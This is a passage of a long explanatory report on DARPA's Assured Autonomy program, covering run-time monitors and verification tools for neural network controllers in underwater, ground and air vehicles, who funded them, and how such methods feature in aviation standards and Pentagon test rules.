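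### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and broken assumptions

Vanderbilt also developed monitors for conditions that design-time analysis did not cover. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) used a learned component to detect and locate faults in a BlueROV, a small commercial underwater vehicle. Because this component can be wrong, they added a monitor based on conformal prediction, which belongs to the same family of statistical techniques as NNV3's sampling mode.

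The monitor compares each new reading with a calibration set of normal readings. Suppose the set has 999 readings and only four of them are at least as unusual as the new one. The chance that a normal reading would be this unusual is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5 percent. If the vehicle took ten readings a second, an alarm set at that threshold would go off by mistake about three times a minute, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from several readings.

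Conformal prediction limits the rate of false alarms when conditions are normal. It does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a dangerous input, because an input can look ordinary and still mislead the network. Other Vanderbilt researchers tried different approaches to the same problem. Vardhan's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* lists a detector based on random cut forests, which measure how easily random divisions of the data isolate a new point, and a method for generating tests that provoke rare failures.

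The University of Pennsylvania's monitors check whether the assumptions behind a proof hold, which the racing car's crashes had shown was necessary. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) presents a method that estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates into a level of confidence in the proof. The team tested the method on an underwater vehicle simulator that Northrop Grumman had helped develop.

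It is not obvious how to combine the estimates. If a proof needs two assumptions and each has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 64 percent if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent depending on how they are related. Low confidence means that the proof may not apply, not that a collision is likely. The vehicle may still be safe for reasons the proof does not cover.

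### ReSonAte: estimating risk during a mission

ReSonAte, another Vanderbilt tool, estimates how likely an accident is under the current conditions. It comes closest to the dynamic assurance case DARPA asked for, because its estimate changes with the vehicle's condition and surroundings.

The tool works from bowtie diagrams, which safety engineers use to show how an accident could happen. The left side shows threats, such as an obstacle ahead of the vehicle, the middle shows the event in which the vehicle loses control of the situation, and the right side shows the consequences. Barriers along each path represent measures that can stop the sequence.

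As an illustration, suppose that a vehicle meets two obstacles an hour. The avoidance controller fails to respond to 1 percent of them, and an emergency stop fails in 10 percent of the cases that remain. The expected number of collisions per hour is

2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002

or one in 500 hours. Now suppose a monitor reports that the sonar images no longer resemble the training data, and that the controller fails 20 percent of the time in such conditions. The result is 0.04 collisions per hour, or one in 25 hours. The vehicle could then slow down or abandon the mission, although no component has actually failed.

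Such an estimate depends on accurate probabilities, and ReSonAte's came from simulation, which is least reliable for the rare events that matter most. The calculation above also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the emergency stop uses the same sonar as the avoidance controller, bad images could disable both, and the true risk could be up to ten times higher than the estimate.

Odu, Belle and colleagues, who were outside the program, later included ReSonAte's assurance case template in a test of whether language models can write assurance cases (*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, 2024). The models could follow such templates but did worse than human experts.

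### After a thruster failure

NNV computes reachable sets before a mission, and the computation can take minutes or hours. Vanderbilt also developed a fast method that runs on the vehicle. It uses the vehicle's current state and a model of its motion to calculate everywhere the vehicle could be in the near future, without analyzing the network's internals. If that set touches an obstacle, the behavior tree can switch to a safer action.

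The method represents sets as boxes, which are imprecise but quick to compute. It is also an "anytime" algorithm, which produces a rough answer quickly and uses any remaining time to improve it. The monitor can therefore meet a fixed deadline on a small onboard computer.

Johnson's slides show the method on a simulated vehicle that loses a thruster while following a pipeline. The monitor computes one reachable set for normal control and another for the damaged vehicle, because the damage can make a safe maneuver unsafe. For example, if an obstacle lies 10 meters straight ahead and the vehicle immediately turns on its normal circle of 15 meters' radius, it passes 3 meters from the obstacle. If the failure doubles the radius to 30 meters, the vehicle passes only 1.6 meters away, closer than the 2-meter limit that the Vanderbilt team used in its proof.

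In another simulation, the vehicle had to stay within a fixed boundary. The monitor allowed for an error of 0.025 percent in position, speed and heading. A percentage is an odd way to state a position error, because the size of the error then depends on where the map's origin is. If the percentage applies to the coordinates, the monitor allowed for 2.5 centimeters at 100 meters from the origin and 50 centimeters at 2 kilometers. A real vehicle without satellite navigation may have much larger position errors, which also grow with time.

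These demonstrations show that the monitor can detect a loss of maneuverability and predict its consequences. They do not include a count of missed dangers or false alarms, and the result depends on an accurate model of the damaged vehicle. For example, if the model assumes that a failed thruster has stopped, the monitor's prediction could be wrong when the thruster is stuck at full power.

### Verifying the sonar network

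The vehicle finds the pipe with a segmentation network that labels the pixels of a sonar image, for example as pipe or background. According to Johnson, the images were 100 by 512 pixels. Vanderbilt trained the network on synthetic images and then analyzed it on real sonar data. Johnson describes the accuracy on real data as "acceptable" but gives no figure.

The team used NNV to prove that changes to the test images, up to a certain size, could not alter the network's output. This is the strongest link between the underwater proofs and the real world, because the images came from an actual sonar. Johnson's slides don't give the size of the changes or the number of images, and one includes the remark "I have to be a little vague here". The result is hard to judge without the size, since the changes could be as tiny as those in the proofs about Boeing's obstacle classifier.

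Johnson does give figures for a similar analysis of a 21-layer network that labels handwritten digits in images from a public dataset. The regions the network marked overlapped the correct ones by 87.3 percent on average, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. NNV took about 20 seconds to analyze an image in which an attacker could darken four pixels. Those images have 1,568 pixels, while the sonar images have 51,200, about 33 times as many.

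Even a strong robustness result would not show that the network finds the pipe, because the network could just as consistently misidentify a ridge of sand as a pipe.

### What is missing from the public record

DARPA's account of Phase 1 describes physical tests of the MRZR and an underwater "demonstration platform", but does not give the number of runs, failure rates or test conditions, or state whether the underwater vehicle went to sea. The research papers are more precise, but they mostly describe simplified models and simulators, so their figures cannot supply the details missing from DARPA's account.

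No public report of a Phase 2 or Phase 3 demonstration on either vehicle has been found. The Army evaluators' comments on the retrained MRZR controller may come from Phase 2, but Kopylov and colleagues do not date them. When Johnson spoke in February 2024, nearly two years after the program's planned end, his examples of a moving underwater vehicle still came from simulation. Later tests may not have been publicly reported, and his remark about the sonar network suggests that at least some results were not for release.

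## Air Force and Navy research money

The developers of NNV and Verisig acknowledge money from DARPA, the Air Force and the Navy, sometimes for the same work. The office that signs a defense research contract is often spending another agency's money, so these acknowledgments do not always show who paid.

### One contract, two agencies

A US defense contract number begins with six characters for the office that awarded it, followed by two digits for the fiscal year, a letter for the type of agreement, and a serial number. FA8750-18-C-0089 is a contract (C) that the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) office in Rome, New York, awarded in fiscal year 2018. It paid Vanderbilt University to develop the ALC toolchain. The award notice published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, names AFRL as the contracting activity and does not mention DARPA.

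HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*, which republishes the federal spending record, also gives AFRL as the awarding office. But it lists the funding office as HR0011, which is DARPA, and the account as the Defense-Wide research account, which is separate from the Air Force's own. AFRL was acting as DARPA's purchasing agent. HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* shows the same arrangement for HRL Laboratories, which worked on the Army vehicle:

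| | Vanderbilt University | HRL Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Awarding office | AFRL, Rome | AFRL, Rome |
| Funding office | DARPA | DARPA |
| Value at award | $7.2 million | $10.0 million |
| Total obligated | $9.9 million | $11.1 million |
| Planned end | April 2022 | May 2022 |
| End after extensions | August 2024 | September 2024 |

HigherGov's account data cover only about 4 percent of Vanderbilt's money and 30 percent of HRL's, so the funding office is the evidence for the rest. About a tenth of Vanderbilt's total came from pandemic relief laws.

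The end dates show that work under Assured Autonomy continued for more than two years after the planned finish in April 2022.

DARPA placed contracts through other offices before the program began. A list of contracts it funded in 2015 includes some placed through an Army electronics command, a Navy systems center in Charleston and an Air Force center. The Navy still places contracts for DARPA. SAM Daily's *DARPA Business Process Logic Program Award* (2024) records one that a Navy office in Charleston gave Vanderbilt for an unrelated DARPA program.

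An acknowledgment of AFRL with an FA8750 number is therefore poor evidence that the Air Force funded the work. AFRL probably played the same role in the joint contract behind Verisig. Its staff may also have helped oversee the research, which would be a contribution but not a financial one.

### How a grant differs from a DARPA contract

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which is part of AFRL, pays for basic research, mostly at universities. Its award numbers begin with FA9550. In FA9550-18-1-0122, for example, 18 is the year and the 1 after it marks a grant.

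US agencies use contracts to buy something for the government and grants to support work that serves a public purpose. Vanderbilt's contract called for "an integrated design tool suite and reusable operation support components". DARPA expected its contractors to apply their tools to vehicles that other companies owned. Vanderbilt's contract reimbursed its costs without a fee, while HRL received a fixed fee on top of its costs. Under cost-reimbursement contracts like these, researchers generally promise their best efforts but don't guarantee success.

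In May 2018, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research invited proposals for a university center on assured autonomy. According to HigherGov's *Center of Excellence* (2018), the funding was a grant open only to US educational institutions, and proposals had to be unclassified. The University of Florida won it with three other universities. Duke University's *Pajic, Zavlanos Part of the New Air Force Center of Excellence* reports terms of $2 million for two years, with extensions up to six years and $6 million.

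The center's research was broader than neural networks. According to AFRL's *University of Florida set to become home for Air Force research*, the Air Force wanted autonomous systems to carry out missions with "verifiable assurances" even when an adversary interferes with their sensors and communications. The researchers had to investigate this problem and report their findings, but a grant does not normally require a finished product.

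The Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy's counterpart to AFOSR, supports university research in much the same way. Verisig's Navy funding was presumably a grant of this kind. Such grants let a group work on a method before there is a vehicle to test it on, but they give the military less control over whether the result becomes a usable tool.

### Who paid for the three tools

The table below lists the funders that the main papers acknowledge, with some award numbers. It includes *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, which used NNV and which AFRL cleared for release in 2020. A contract that AFRL's Rome office gave Vanderbilt in June 2023 appears to have funded NNV3. The contract is recorded in SAM Daily's *Assured Neuro-Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* (2023).

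| Tool | Paper | Military funders | Civilian and industrial funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor | *Reluplex* (2017) | None | Intel |
| Marabou | *Marabou 2.0* (2024) | None | US National Science Foundation (2211505); US–Israel Binational Science Foundation (2020250, 2021769); Israel Science Foundation (3420/21); European Research Council (101112713); Britain's EPSRC (EP/T026952/1); National Natural Science Foundation of China (62161146001); Ford (199909); two Stanford centers |
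| NNV | *NNV* (2020) | DARPA (apparently FA8750-18-C-0089); AFOSR | National Science Foundation |
| NNV | Closed-loop ACAS Xu study (2020) | DARPA (FA8750-18-C-0089); AFOSR (FA9550-18-1-0122, FA9550-19-1-0288) | National Science Foundation (1918450) |
| NNV | *NNV3* (2026) | DARPA (apparently FA8750-23-C-0518) | Department of Energy; National Science Foundation |
| Verisig | *Verisig* (2018) | DARPA and AFRL, one joint contract; Navy | National Science Foundation |

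Military money clearly mattered for NNV and Verisig, but the evidence that it mattered for Marabou is weaker. Any DARPA money for Marabou's 2019 version may have come through Collins Aerospace, which worked with Stanford under the program. AFCEA's notice lists another contract from the Rome office, FA8750-18-C-0099, which apparently went to Collins in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

Acknowledgments do not give amounts, so a longer list of funders does not mean a larger share. But Wu and colleagues do state which authors each funder supported. The British grant, for example, supported three of the seventeen authors, and the Chinese grant supported one.

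### ACAS Xu over a whole encounter

Earlier work with Reluplex had shown what the ACAS Xu networks advise at a single moment. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues asked whether that advice keeps two aircraft apart over a whole encounter. One of the five researchers, Kerianne Hobbs, came from AFRL. The research was only partly the Air Force's own, because the other four came from Vanderbilt, Stony Brook and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, and part of the money came from Vanderbilt's DARPA contract.

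The researchers defined ten encounters between an unmanned aircraft and an intruder at the same altitude. The intruder approached from the left, right, behind or head-on, or the unmanned aircraft caught up with it. In nine of the encounters, the two aircraft flew in roughly the same direction, because US rules assign different altitudes to eastbound and westbound traffic. The safety requirement was that they stay at least 500 feet apart.

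In one encounter, the intruder starts 43,736 feet directly to the left and flies at 1,050 feet per second, angled about 25 degrees toward the unmanned aircraft. It closes the sideways gap at 437 feet per second, so the two would collide after 100 seconds if neither turned. At the published speeds and headings, the aircraft would collide in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, called "Right Gaining", they would pass about 4,500 feet apart without any advice, so it is a much weaker test.

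Every two seconds, the previous advisory determines which of five networks runs next. If the possible positions in a set lead to different advisories, the verifier has to split the set and follow each part with a different network. The team tried this with NNV and with nnenum, another tool based on star sets. Both found the unmanned aircraft safe in all ten encounters, but they covered different amounts of ground:

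| | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions covered | 200 by 200 feet in nine cases | 10,000 by 400 feet in all ten |
| How it handled the aircraft's motion | Over-approximation | Straight-line approximation around each small set |

The area nnenum covered was 100 times as large. For NNV, the researchers also used simulations to skip the early part of each encounter, while the network's output was still "clear of conflict", and added the uncertainty in position only later. When the intruder came from directly behind, uncertainty in both directions made NNV split its sets until it ran out of memory, so the researchers varied only the sideways position.

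The larger result from nnenum also has a weakness, because it relies on a straight-line approximation of distance. Suppose an intruder is 43,736 feet directly behind, and the unmanned aircraft may be up to 5,000 feet to one side. The approximation treats the distance as unchanged by the sideways shift, but the true distance can be 285 feet greater. If the tool splits the set until the shift is at most 500 feet, the error falls to about 3 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that splitting makes the approximation very accurate and that the computed sets resemble their simulations, but they do not describe a guaranteed bound on the remaining error. Without one, the result is strong numerical evidence but not quite a proof in the strict sense.

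Neither analysis allowed for errors in speed or heading. At 1,050 feet per second, a heading error of one degree shifts an aircraft by more than 1,800 feet in 100 seconds. The model also lets aircraft change their rate of turn instantly, an assumption that caused trouble on the Army vehicle. The five networks are those for aircraft at the same altitude, and the other 40 were left for later work. The study reports no running times, only that nnenum finished in "reasonable analysis time".

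A journal version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), repeats the claim that safety is guaranteed in every scenario when the starting position is uncertain.

The 2020 study also criticized some of the original properties. The first was of little practical interest, though it took Reluplex 110 hours, much of the computing done in 2017. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed number, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues called an artifact of the network's design. They suggested checking instead whether the network chooses "clear of conflict".

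DARPA's aircraft testbeds provided real hardware, but they produced no published closed-loop proof about a network that flew on them. The ACAS Xu study involved no flying, but it gave the Air Force results about the distance between two aircraft, which is the outcome that matters, and it supplied ten encounters on which to test other tools.

### Hazards of a neural network wingman

In AFRL's other study, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash but did not try to prove anything about a network. In the test, a neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. The wingman would carry a safety pilot and would be either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, a heavily modified F-16.

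They used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding accidents that can happen even when no component breaks. Engineers first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw every command and report that passes between people, software and aircraft. For each one, they ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or not long enough, and they write a requirement to prevent each dangerous result.

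The team listed five kinds of loss, including death or injury, damage to the aircraft and mission failure. The six hazards include flying too close to another aircraft, leaving the permitted airspace and maneuvering hard enough to hurt the pilot. Losing the recorded data is also on the list, since the purpose of a test flight is to collect data.

#### Three layers of protection

The first layer is a run-time assurance filter that changes the network's command as little as possible. Let h be the margin of safety, for example the distance between the aircraft minus a required 500 feet. The filter picks the command closest to the network's that satisfies

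(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. With α(h) = 0.1h, the wingman may close at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,500 feet away, but only 10 feet per second when it is 600 feet away. If the network asks for 30 at 600 feet, the filter reduces the speed to 10. If it asks for 8, the filter leaves the command alone. Boeing's system instead chose between two complete plans.

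The margin must also allow for slowing down. An aircraft closing at 50 feet per second that can reduce this speed by 10 feet per second every second needs another 125 feet to stop closing. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define safety by whether the wingman can still avoid a violation, not just by its current position.

The second layer is a monitor built into the test aircraft, which returns control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on speed, roll or structural load. The safety pilot is the third layer. The monitor does not check the distance to the lead aircraft, so only the pilot backs up the filter against a collision.

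The pilot's eyesight is also the main independent check on the lead's position. The network and the filter receive the same position reports, so a wrong report could cause errors in both. Under the requirements, each aircraft must therefore check the reports for plausibility, and the wingman must tolerate small delays and follow a contingency plan when its uncertainty grows too large.

The network would learn some rules in training that the filter would not enforce. Within 500 feet, for instance, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should stay low enough for its pilot to see the lead. The safety pilot has to know not to rely on the filter to enforce these rules.

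#### An error in the specification

The study also contains an example of a faulty specification. It defines headings as clockwise from north, but its printed formula for the wingman's target position swaps the sine and cosine. If the lead aircraft were flying north, a command to fly directly behind it would put the target directly to the lead's left. The error is presumably in the paper and not in any flight software. A filter that enforced only a minimum distance would not catch it, because a position beside the lead can be far enough away.

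#### What the Air Force gained

DARPA's testbeds showed monitors responding to faults that testers had created. The hazard analysis gave the Air Force a list of who or what is responsible for each danger and a set of requirements that engineers can check, both for use before a flight. For example, the team found that software should verify that a test starts far enough from the lead aircraft and the edge of the airspace for the filter to help.

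The analysis leaves designers to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms. It also assumes daylight, good weather, no adversary and a lead aircraft that flies planned maneuvers, so its requirements would have to expand considerably before operational use.

This is the clearer case of Air Force research. Its funding sources included two AFRL directorates, an AFRL contract, the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center and a University of Cincinnati program, but not DARPA. One of the researchers did work for Galois, which was also an Assured Autonomy contractor.

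### Awards still running in 2025 and 2026

The Air Force's larger current awards concern autonomy in general, so their values do not measure spending on neural network verification. Defense Daily reports an $88 million AFRL contract with the University of Dayton Research Institute to develop and evaluate autonomous capabilities until February 2027. AFRL also has a contract with Howard University for a research center on tactical autonomy. HigherGov lists that contract's ceiling as $90 million, of which the Air Force had used 15 percent, and shows an ordering period that now runs to January 2028.

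There seems to be no public record of a new Air Force or Navy award in 2025 or 2026 specifically for neural network verification. The acknowledgments for the 2025 verification competition and for NNV3 show that money has still reached the field. If NNV3's contract is the one from June 2023, AFRL's Rome office is still signing contracts funded by DARPA, as it did in 2018.

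## What passed into standards, test policy and acquisition

The contracts and grants behind Assured Autonomy paid for software, papers and demonstrations. Transition is a separate step, in which a military service, a contractor or a rule-making body puts such results to use. People use the word for anything from a tool that anyone can download to a weapon that officials approved because of a proof. The scale below separates five degrees of transition and shows the highest degree that public evidence supports for each of the program's two main methods.

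| Degree | What it takes | Formal verification of neural networks | Run-time assurance around neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Outsiders can obtain the tools | Yes | Yes |
| Use | A contractor applies the method to a real network | Yes, on experimental networks | Yes, on experimental aircraft |
| Naming | A standard or official guide names the method | Partly, in a report written with Europe's aviation regulator | Yes, in a civil standard |
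| Requirement | A contract obliges a supplier to apply it | No known public example | No known public example |
| Reliance | Officials approve a fielded system partly because of it | No known public example | No known public example |

Not every "yes" resulted from the program. Collins Aerospace based its architecture on the 2017 edition of ASTM's run-time assurance standard, which came out the year before research under Assured Autonomy began, so in this case the standard influenced the program.

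### Tools and people

DARPA released the program's tools through CPS-VO, an online community for researchers who work on cyber-physical systems. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also lists a planned release through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. That release would probably have done more to move the tools into military use, because the center's job was to get AI adopted across the military, while a research portal mostly attracts researchers. It is unclear whether the planned release took place.

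The Pentagon folded the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. The office issues guidance on testing AI and is supposed to coordinate common tools for testing and verifying it across the department. It also manages a "responsible AI" toolkit of assessments for AI projects. There is no clear public evidence that the office distributes a verifier such as NNV, though doing so would suit its role.

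The Pentagon's operational test office wrote in 2022 that it expected the program's methods to end up in commercial and defense design products. MathWorks' verification products partly meet that expectation, although the leading verifier the company now offers did not come from the program's best-known tool teams.

The program also trained people and connected them with companies. ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), a set of slides from a panel held by a University of Maryland research laboratory, includes Neema's map of who worked on what. He divided the tool work into six problems:

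| Problem | Performers |
|---|---|
| Formal verification | Collins with Stanford, Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania, HRL with Carnegie Mellon, Imperial |
| Generating tests in simulation | Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Collins with Minnesota |
| Generating monitors | Collins with Kestrel, Vanderbilt, Galois, DOLL |
| Monitoring during operation | Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Pennsylvania |
| Resilience and recovery | Collins, Galois, DOLL |
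| Assurance cases | SGT, Vanderbilt, Collins, Pennsylvania |

Collins and Vanderbilt University each appear in five of the six rows. Collins sells avionics, which need regulatory approval. Most of the public evidence that a contractor used the program's methods involves Collins, whose engineers analyzed Boeing's collision-avoidance network with Marabou. In a 2023 list of methods for trustworthy machine learning, Cofer recommended Marabou, NNV, α,β-CROWN and Imperial's VeriNet. This evidence shows that formal verification has been used, but only on experimental networks. There is no public evidence that Collins has sold a product whose approval depended on one of these tools.

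### ANSR, the follow-on program

DARPA assessed Assured Autonomy in June 2022, when it announced a successor. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) credits the earlier program with verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies and a framework for assurance cases, and describes two problems that remained.

One problem is repair. Verification and simulation had made it quicker to find a network's defects, but engineers could fix them only by retraining, which does not guarantee that a defect disappears. The other problem is that, although run-time assurance keeps a vehicle safe, an unreliable network can trigger the backup controller so often that the vehicle cannot complete its mission. If a network made 200 decisions during a flight, and each had a 1 percent chance of triggering a fallback that ends the mission, the aircraft would complete its mission on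 only about 13 percent of flights, even if it never had an accident.

DARPA concluded that the learned components themselves had to change, and that better tools for checking networks were not enough. ANSR funds hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, equations or small programs. In one possible training procedure that DARPA sketched, the network first adjusts to the data as usual. The software then searches for a combination of known rules and equations that would reproduce the same data. It scores the network and the symbolic part together and repeats both steps until the symbolic part stops changing.

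If a camera system reports that a truck has moved 200 meters in one second, a network that treats each image separately cannot detect the error. A hybrid system with a rule about how fast trucks can travel could detect that at least one of the two sightings is wrong. Engineers can also read such a rule and prove things about it, which is difficult with millions of network weights.

The program's test mission is surveillance of a crowded city. A person specifies an area, and an aircraft explores it without further help, avoids collisions, and builds up a picture of who is there and what they are doing. The aircraft also carries what DARPA calls an "effects payload", whose use a human supervises. DARPA planned three phases, of the same lengths as those in Assured Autonomy:

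| Phase | Length | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Separate parts of the mission, in simulation |
| 2 | 15 months | The whole mission, with perception and maneuvering together |
| 3 | 15 months | Live exercises at military facilities, with feedback from soldiers |

DARPA seems to have changed its approach to evaluation because of what it learned from Assured Autonomy, where the owners of the vehicles were supposed to validate the tool developers' claims. ANSR has a separate team that tests developers' claims by attacking their systems with altered scenes and deceptive inputs. The goal is for a system to lose less than 5 percent of its performance under these attacks.

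DARPA also wanted an "order of magnitude" improvement over existing systems. It put the accuracy of object recognition with a moderate amount of training data at about 60 percent, which cannot rise tenfold. If the target refers to the error rate, it would have to fall from 40 percent to 4 percent.

DARPA told bidders to assume a start date of January 5, 2023, so the program would end around the beginning of 2027. As of October 2026, no results measured against its targets appear to be public. The program has helped fund the verification competition and, apparently, NNV3, and it includes a Collins project called NeuroSPAR. These are signs of continued research, which count as availability on the scale above.

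### Why civil aviation rules do not fit neural networks

The program's tools are most likely to influence official rules through civil aviation. Military airworthiness practice draws on civil standards, and companies such as Boeing and Collins build aircraft and equipment for both markets.

Civil standards assume that people write the software. Developers of critical software have to measure structural coverage, the share of the code their tests have exercised. If no test reaches some part of the code, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for.

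Cofer points out that this measure is useless for a neural network because it is too easy to reach 100 percent. In the small network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x + 0.5) - ReLU(x), both ReLUs are active at x = 1 and inactive at x = -1. Tests at these two points exercise every branch of the code but don't check how the network behaves between them.

Developers also cannot trace a network's weights to requirements, so regulators need some other way to rule out unintended behavior. An outline of the new standard that Cofer presented in 2023 has developers examine three properties of the trained network:

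- **Generalization:** how the network responds to new inputs that lie between its training examples.
- **Stability:** whether a small change to a training example can cause a large change in the output.
- **Robustness:** how the network responds near the edge of the conditions for which it was designed.

The terms can be confusing, because researchers who build verifiers usually call the second property local robustness. Tools such as Marabou and NNV can prove it for a small network. Generalization is harder to prove, because someone first has to specify the right answer in situations the training data do not cover.

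### The Collins report for the European regulator

In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) completed *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). According to Cofer, it proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for some of EASA's main certification objectives. A means of compliance is a way for a company to show it has met a rule.

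The partners demonstrated the idea on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment, a problem that VNN-COMP also includes. They checked data quality with statistical methods, then used formal verification to check the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. A monotonic output moves in only one direction as an input increases. For example, a part's predicted life should not go up when a sensor shows more wear.

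An engineer can prove that more wear never increases a part's predicted life by giving the verifier two copies of the network. The verifier searches for two inputs that differ only in the wear reading, where the more worn part gets the longer predicted life. If no such pair exists, the property holds. However, the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs from n to 2n, so the maximum number of cases rises from 2^n to 2^(2n). A fairly simple property can therefore be much harder to prove than a bound on a single output.

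The ForMuLA report is the best evidence that formal verification has been named as a method, since EASA, a regulator, took part in it. But the report does not bind EASA or any company. Its demonstration also concerned maintenance, where an error is usually less urgent than a wrong steering command.

### Which networks could come first

In the same 2023 talk, Cofer suggested two ways to start certifying networks. In the first, for functions whose failure would have only minor consequences, developers could treat the network as a black box and test whether it meets its requirements, much as they already do with other software for such functions.

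The second is for simple networks, by which he meant those with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. He thought these could qualify for even the most critical functions. Developers would have to manage their training data rigorously and use formal methods, ordinary mathematics or extremely dense testing to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behavior.

Dense testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Trying 1,000 values for each of two inputs takes a million tests. With five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, it takes 10^15 tests, or about 32 years at a million tests a second. Formal methods are therefore most useful for networks that have too many inputs for dense testing but are still small enough for a verifier.

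Cofer judged that complex networks, including those that interpret images, could not yet meet the objectives, which rules out TaxiNet. Boeing's collision-avoidance network, with eight numerical inputs, is closer to the kind he thought could meet them. But verification with Marabou revealed several faults in it, so a network simple enough to verify may still fail.

His judgment still looks sound for the most critical functions. Verifiers have improved since 2023, but proofs about tiny changes to individual images are far from a proof that a network recognizes a runway in all the weather and lighting it might encounter.

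### The SAE and EUROCAE standard

The standards bodies SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write rules for machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the committee's main document, ARP6983/ED-324, as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the standard follows a W-shaped process, which combines two of the usual V-shaped processes that run from requirements to detailed design and then through testing. The first V covers designing and validating the trained model, and the second covers implementing and verifying it on the computer that will run it. A developer therefore has to show that a network still works after being converted for a small onboard computer. Part of NNV3 addresses this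 problem.

The first edition will be narrow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides about the seventh draft, limits it in three ways:

- Developers must train the network with supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer.
- The network must not keep learning after it enters service.
- The network can have a development assurance level of C at most.

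These levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. Level C is for functions whose failure would have major consequences, such as a large increase in the crew's workload. The draft is therefore more conservative than Cofer's view in 2023 that simple networks could qualify at level A.

The first edition would not cover Boeing's collision-avoidance network because it learned by reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks' training would qualify because they learned from a table of correct answers, but designers would probably need an assurance level above C because a midair collision could be catastrophic.

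Run-time assurance may offer a way around the limit, which applies to the level of an individual component. Aviation practice can allow a component a lower level than the function it serves if independent parts contain its failures, and a verified monitor and backup could be those parts. If regulators accept this argument, the draft's limit makes the program's work on monitors more valuable than its work on proofs, at least for critical functions.

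The standard is late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for working group WG-114 still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Publication would not make formal verification compulsory. The committee describes its process as objective-based, which generally means that developers have to show certain things but can choose how. A proof from NNV or Marabou could then be one way to meet an objective, and a company that preferred extensive testing could argue for that instead.

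### Regulation in Europe and the United States

Standards matter more once a regulator recognizes them, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* expects EASA to recognize this one. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

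In June 2026 EASA also extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and what it calls advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The program's vehicles steer themselves, so they would probably count as advanced automation, which the first proposed regulations do not cover.

In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* reviews methods for verifying and validating learned components in aircraft. The research ended in September 2024, and the report came out in June 2026. It still describes uncertainty about how to use machine learning in aircraft and certify it with confidence.

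### What the Pentagon's test rules require

The Pentagon's developmental testing helps engineers find faults and checks whether a new system meets its specifications. Operational testing shows whether troops can use the system effectively under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, explains that the department's instructions and manuals set out the testing requirements, and its guidebooks describe how to meet them.

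The most relevant binding text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, and governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The terms "formal verification" and "run-time assurance" do not appear in it. In the manual, "verification" of a trained model in its operational setting means running operational test cases, which verification researchers would call testing.

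The manual gives other techniques as examples of the latest science. In differential testing, testers compare similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. In fuzz testing, they feed a program random or unexpected inputs. In combinatorial testing, they systematically cover the interactions between conditions. Ten conditions with four settings each have more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover every pair of settings. Such runs find faults efficiently, but they cannot prove that there are none.

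The manual also requires a set of test data that developers never see, so that they cannot tune a network to it. It gives testers access to the developers' training data, which Berkeley's researchers initially lacked when they tested TaxiNet.

#### Where the program's methods could fit

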